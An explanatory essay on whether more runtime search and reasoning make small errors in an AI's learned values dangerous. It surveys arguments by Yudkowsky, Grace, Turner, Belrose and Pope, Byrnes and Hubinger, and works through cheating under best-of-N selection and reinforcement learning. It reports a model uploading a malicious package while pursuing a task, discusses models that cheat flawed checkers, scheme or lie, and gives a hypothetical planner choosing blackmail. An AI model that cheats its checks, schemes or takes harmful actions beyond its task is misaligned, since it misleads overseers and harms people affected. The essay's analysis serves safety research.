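Anthropic found two recurring problems in cybersecurity incidents involving its own models: Claude tended to ignore or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software repository. More reasoning could help a model notice that its surroundings are real, but it could also give the model more chances to explain the evidence away, so how reasoning effort affects such mistakes needs to be tested directly.

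### Separating search, habit and setup

Selecting among many attempts can make cheating more common without any change in the model. Suppose a model solves a very hard task honestly in 0.1% of attempts and cheats in 1%, and a flawed checker accepts both. If the system makes up to 100 attempts and returns the first one the checker accepts, it returns a cheating solution 61% of the time and an honest one only 6% of the time.

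Training with the same checker can instead teach the model to cheat. If training rewards every accepted attempt, ten out of eleven rewarded attempts on this task are cheats. The next model may then cheat on its first try, with no search at runtime. On an easier task, where half of attempts are honest solutions, cheats would be only about 2% of the rewarded attempts. Hard tasks with weak checks are therefore the most likely to produce this habit, and anyone who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the model found the cheat by searching or learned it in training.

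A controlled experiment would change each suspected cause separately.

| Suspected cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | the effort setting | model, prompt, tools and tasks |
| Explicit search | one long chain, or many short ones with a scorer | model and total compute |
| Habits from reinforcement learning | versions of the model from before and after that training | prompt, tools and compute |
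| The task's setup | wording, difficulty, and whether the test has a flaw | model and compute |

Researchers would need a hidden check of whether each solution was real. They would also have to record cheating per attempt and per step, to tell whether a model was more inclined to cheat or just had more chances to. Copies of each task without the flaw would show whether the model could solve it honestly. Readable chains of thought would help establish why a model cheated, but this will become harder if models do more of their reasoning through recurrent depth.

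Researchers would need about 700 independent attempts at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in cheating from 10% to 15%. Three effort levels, two versions of the model and two versions of each task make 12 settings, which would require 8,400 attempts. At ten million tokens each, those attempts would use 84 billion tokens, nearly three times what Agarwal and colleagues generated for their comparison of runtime methods. Outside researchers could test the effort levels on commercial models, but they would need a developer's help to compare versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

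## The dispute over search and learned values

Without controlled experiments, people have mostly argued from theory about whether more runtime search would make flawed values dangerous. Many of the arguments predate reasoning models and concern future systems that compare huge numbers of plans for changing the world. The two sides disagree about how much harm a small error in values would do, whether trained models use their values to rank plans at all, and how far search can move a system away from the behaviour it learned.

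### The case for concern

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit human values. For example, a mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not care whether it had done either. Yudkowsky claims that more than one value is so important that omitting it alone would ruin the future, but he doesn't claim this of every value. He also doubts that a powerful system would notice and correct the mistake, because it would judge any correction by the values it already has.

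*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, explains how a trained network could learn to carry out its own search. Such a network looks through options for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Training selects the network for its behaviour, so this objective may differ from the one its developers intended. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives a reason to expect such networks. He argues that large tasks break down into many subgoals, so a network would benefit from general-purpose search, a single process that takes almost any goal and returns a plan.

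Applied to runtime compute, the argument is roughly this:

1. Training gives a model values that differ at least slightly from the intended ones.
2. The model searches for plans and keeps those that rate highest by its own values.
3. More runtime compute lets it find plans with more extreme ratings.
4. Plans that rate extremely highly by slightly wrong values are very bad by the right ones.
5. More runtime compute therefore makes small errors in values dangerous.

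Few people dispute that training is imprecise, but each of the other premises has its critics.

### How far compute can take a system

Millidge takes an intermediate view, that the danger depends on the kind of optimizer. With enough compute, a direct optimizer can diverge arbitrarily from its past behaviour, so its safety depends entirely on its reward function. An amortized optimizer can diverge only as far as its training generalizes. If dangerous behaviour is rare in the data, a better model should produce less of it, and the main risk is that the network generalizes wrongly.

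For example, someone might ask a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to align AI. No such book exists in the training data, so even a perfect predictor would write what people today imagine the book would contain. A direct optimizer that can recognise a correct answer is not limited to what people today imagine.

In 2022, Millidge thought that near-term systems would probably be mostly amortized, and therefore safer, though he was very unsure. He also doubted that networks would contain powerful internal search, because information passed through a fixed number of layers with no loops. Long chains of thought and recurrent depth have since loosened that limit. The networks that researchers have examined most closely, which play chess and Sokoban, do look ahead, but each uses mechanisms specialised for its one game.

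Training has also changed. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns from its own successful attempts, so its training data is no longer limited to what people wrote and may include cheating that passed a faulty check.

### Small errors and missing parts

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that a small error in values needn't be catastrophic. People's values differ, probably even after long reflection, and one person could reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values therefore span a range, and a slightly misaligned AI's values might fall within it. They would then be no worse, on average, than those of some other person. The argument depends on how close training has to get to human values, which nobody knows.

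Grace also questions whether Yudkowsky's examples resemble the errors that training produces. She compares leaving out boredom to drawing a face without a nose, which a child working from memory might do but a network trained on photographs almost never does. She couldn't think of a slight difference in values that would be both plausible in a well-trained system and disastrous.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommendation system can illustrate the difference between a missing value and a slightly misjudged one. Suppose that, under the same resource limit, its objective includes all four attributes but gives well-being the wrong weight. If $w_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$, full optimization sets that attribute to

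$$x_i = \frac{10\,w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}}$$

The table shows the result for two ideas of what people want. In one, the four attributes add up. In the other, they multiply, so losing any one makes the whole worthless.

| Weight on well-being (correct weight: 1) | Value if attributes add up | Value if attributes multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 625 |
| 0.9 | 20.0 | 620 |
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 473 |
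| 0 | 17.3 | 0 |

A 10% error in the weight loses less than 1% of the value in either case, even though the system optimizes as hard as it can. Omitting well-being loses all of it if the attributes multiply. *On the fragility of values* reaches a similar conclusion, that values are fairly robust once fully spelled out but fragile when someone first tries to define them.

This favours Grace if the model's errors are in how it weights attributes. But the calculation assumes that the model measures each attribute correctly. A model might give well-being the right weight but count constant use of a website as well-being. Harder search could then find cases where people use the site constantly but are not doing well.

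Critics of the face analogy make a similar point. An image generator produces typical faces, but a search for the image that scores highest as a face might find one that doesn't look like a face at all. Grace's analogy fits a policy that writes plans resembling good ones, but it is less reassuring about a system that compares a million plans and keeps the one it rates highest.

### Values as influences on decisions

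Alex Turner, an AI researcher, rejects the assumption that a model must treat its values as a score to maximize. In 2022 he compared two imaginary children, one who cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as hard work and one who cares about working hard. The first child has a reason to look for flaws in his mother's judgement, because he benefits from any plan that fools her. The second has no such reason. He still plans ahead, and walks away from his friends when he predicts that their talk about a video game will distract him in class, but he doesn't search for the plan with the highest possible rating.

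On this account, values are influences that become active in particular situations. If a value is a little too weak, the system adjusts its plans in that direction less often, rather than building a world without the thing it undervalues. An agent that understands its own fallibility also has a reason not to examine every possible plan, since it can predict that some would fool it.

Grace allows that similar systems are possible. An AI might make forecasts and strategic plans, like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, and never consider manipulating everyone's brains to increase sales. She expects customers to prefer such systems if more relentless ones tend to cause damage.

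Critics pointed out that someone who considers a great many plans and picks the one that feels best is hard to distinguish from a maximizer. They also noted that the AI itself decides which plans are tricks, so it may judge a plan clever even if that plan horrifies its developers. Even if Turner is right about how values work, an AI may still learn the wrong ones.

Turner's argument also gives no reason to think that explicit search with a learned scorer is safe. He was about 95% confident that developers would fail to train a grader that can withstand a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter. A model with the second child's values can also be used in a search it didn't choose. If a developer's program samples 1,000 of the model's plans and returns the one with the highest score, the program is maximizing the score regardless of the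 model's values.

### What trained networks generalize

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute one argument for expecting AI models to have dangerous goals. The argument, which the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had described, concerns schemers, models that behave well in training so that they can pursue other goals later. It holds that schemers are likely because they can have almost any goal, while an honest model needs a fairly specific one.

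Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning gives a false result elsewhere. One network learned addition from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers. A function that fits those examples could give any answers for the other pairs, so the functions that fit but can't add vastly outnumber those that can. Training still found a network that could add. Bad solutions do exist, since researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. But ordinary training seldom finds them, and larger networks usually generalize better than small ones.

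One reader replied that researchers had to work out how to prevent this kind of failure, and nobody has yet done so for scheming. The evidence also comes mostly from new examples that are at least somewhat like the training data. A strong search may produce plans unlike anything in that data, and Belrose and Pope accept that it is an open question which learned patterns would dominate in unfamiliar situations.

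Belrose and Pope also argue that an internal objective needn't become the goal of the whole system. Suppose a hospital's planning system generates $N$ plans with a language model, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. As $N$ grows, they expect the system to choose plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery, because nothing in the classifier's training on past medical plans would lead it to give that plan an extreme score.

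This is a good reason to distinguish a useless plan from a cunning one, though both harm patients who need surgery. The argument also depends on the scorer being simple. A more capable scorer might correctly predict that blackmail would prevent lawsuits. The plan would then score highly because the objective was wrong, even though the scorer had the facts right.

### Imitation, reinforcement learning and long tasks

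Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, largely agrees that language models have been safe so far, but expects this to change as AI relies more on reinforcement learning and planning. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he traces the difference to where a system gets its abilities. A language model gets nearly all of them by imitating people, so it also picks up the habits and desires behind human behaviour.

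He illustrates this with made-up numbers for a difficult proof. A network with random parameters would have a $10^{-50}$ probability of writing it. Pre-training raises this to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback to 1%, and RLVR to 30%. By that count, pre-training contributes 47 of about 49.5 orders of magnitude, or 95%. But much of that is learning to write sensible mathematics instead of gibberish. RLVR's factor of 30 turns a model that rarely finds the proof into one that often does, so a small share of the total selection could still have a large effect on what a model pursues.

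Byrnes thinks RLVR is already making models less safe. Training on feedback favours pleasant behaviour, but it can't distinguish a model that will stay pleasant from one that will turn against its users when it gets the chance. RLVR rewards success by any means, and he cites reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. Better training tasks would reduce the problem, but he doesn't know whether they could eliminate it.

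Byrnes also has an answer to the hospital example. He accepts that optimizing a language model too hard against a reward model tends to produce harmless nonsense, such as the word "bean" repeated over and over. He thinks this happens because the model's competence comes from imitation, and strong optimization destroys that competence. In his view, reinforcement learning that could build competence from nothing would instead produce a capable agent with strange goals, and he expects future AI to be of this kind. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees with those who expect powerful AI to have more in common with MuZero than with language models, but denies that they know how to make it safe.

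*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) states his argument more generally (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Byrnes claims that, in practice, an AI can accomplish difficult things only by imitating people or by searching for actions that achieve its goals. In his view, search makes an AI ruthless unless developers find a way to prevent this. An AI that searches for ways to make someone happy might, for instance, drug them by force. He believes that imitation can't take AI far beyond human knowledge, so developers will eventually turn to search, in language models or in other kinds of AI.

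A reader objected that a language model might keep the human-like goals it learned by imitation even after reinforcement learning had made it a much better planner. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models work in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make scientific progress, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks they would have to select ideas that help achieve goals, and that over the centuries this would dilute the influence of pre-training. This is a reason to worry about long periods of learning, but it has little bearing on a model with fixed parameters that thinks for an hour instead of a minute.

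Hubinger also locates the danger mainly in training. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), written when he was at Anthropic, he judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned". His main concern is still heavy reinforcement learning on long tasks that affect the world, such as running a business, although developers had not yet done much of it. Such training rewards gathering resources and influence, and he expects enough of it to create coherent agents with long-term goals. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic.

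Others have become less worried. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the three researchers behind *Catastrophic Goodhart*, quit his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer disagrees with the optimists.

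### One spending plan, four ways to choose it

Byrnes complains that people treat optimization pressure as an outside force, when an AI optimizes for something only if it wants to. This is true of a system that runs its own search, but a program that selects the best of 1,000 outputs applies pressure even if the model has no goals. It therefore matters whether the search serves the model's objective or someone else's.

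Suppose a company asks a model to plan next year's spending. In one plan out of 500, the model postpones a pension payment until just after the year ends. This makes that year's finances look better but leads to a large penalty later. The company can choose a plan in four ways.

With **an exact checker**, a program confirms that the plan stays within budget and makes every required payment on time. It rejects any plan that postpones the pension payment, however many plans the model writes. If the program doesn't check payment dates and the company uses the first plan that passes, the risk stays at about 0.2%. But if the company ranks the passing plans by cash left at the end of the year, it may favour the plans that postpone the payment. The check is still exact, but the company is measuring the wrong thing. The model's own evaluation of the plans doesn't determine which one is chosen in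 any of these versions.

The company trains a reward model, or scorer, on managers' ratings of past plans. Managers saw the healthy figures but not the later penalty, so the scorer rates plans that postpone the payment above all others. If the model writes 200 plans, there is about a 33% chance that at least one postpones the payment and therefore wins. Choosing the top-rated plan thus selects for the scorer's errors. The company could reduce this effect by replacing the scorer, without changing the model that writes the plans.

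Suppose the model writes 200 plans and rates them itself. If its ratings favour the postponed payment, the chance that it selects such a plan is again 33%, but the choice now reflects the model's own dispositions. The cause may still be a simple factual error, such as not knowing about the penalty, which better information would fix. But if training has taught the model to care about how the year looks, telling it about the penalty may not help. This case comes closest to the argument for concern. The severity depends on whether the model slightly overweights short-term results or ignores later costs altogether.

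The model may also write a single plan after a longer chain of reasoning, with no other scorer. If it spends the extra tokens checking its arithmetic, nothing selects for postponing the payment, and the chance that its plan does so stays near 0.2%. If it rereads the pension rules, the chance may fall. If it thinks of ten separate plans and prefers any that postpone the payment, the chance rises to about 2%. A longer chain therefore puts pressure on learned values only to the extent that it compares plans and the model's preferences decide between them. Turner's argument is most relevant here, because a model that controls its own search can also treat a plan that looks too good as suspect.

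| What chooses the plan | Chance of a postponed payment | What the selection puts pressure on |
|---|---|---|
| Checker that includes payment dates | 0% | the written rules |
| Reward model that favours the trick, 200 plans | 33% | the reward model |
| The model's own ratings, if they favour the trick, 200 plans | 33% | the model's learned values or beliefs |
| Longer chain that refines one plan | about 0.2% | little beyond the original policy |
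| Longer chain that compares ten plans, if the model favours the trick | about 2% | the model's learned values or beliefs |

In every row, the model's learned dispositions also determine which plans it proposes. If it never proposes postponing the payment, sampling a larger number of complete plans can't select that trick.

### How runtime search changes training

Runtime search might reduce the pressure on learned values if it replaces some reinforcement learning. In Byrnes's illustration, RLVR raises the chance of a correct proof from 1% to 30%. Sampling 30 proofs from the earlier model and checking each one in Lean would succeed 26% of the time without changing the model. When the check is less reliable, a developer can quickly replace a faulty runtime scorer, but a model trained with that scorer may keep the bad behavior it learned. Gao and colleagues' results also suggest that training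 can more easily lead to severe over-optimization for a scorer than best-of-N can.

This only works if a suitable scorer is available whenever someone uses the model, and it makes each proof about 30 times as expensive. It also doesn't apply to long chains of thought, which models learned to use well through RLVR. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025) described reinforcement learning on chains of thought as probably safer, because it would largely reward a good process instead of a good result. Its author later withdrew this view and now considers more of this training bad for safety.

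The other effect comes through distillation. In a comment on the same post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that much of the purpose of a model like o1 was to produce training data for its successor, in the form of successful sessions with the dead ends removed.

This training can also pass on the scorer's errors. Suppose the company trains its next model on plans that the flawed reward model selected, about 33% of which postpone the pension payment. A model that imitates them accurately will postpone it in about 33% of its own plans, compared with 0.2% before, even if it writes only one plan at a time and nothing scores it. This can happen without the model learning to seek the reward model's approval. If the company has removed the rejected plans from the data, someone reading the data also can't tell that plans rarely postponed the payment before selection.

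A second, independent check before training would help. If it catches 90% of the plans that postpone the payment and wrongly rejects none of the others, the share of postponing plans in the training data falls from 33% to about 5%, which is still more than 20 times the original model's rate.
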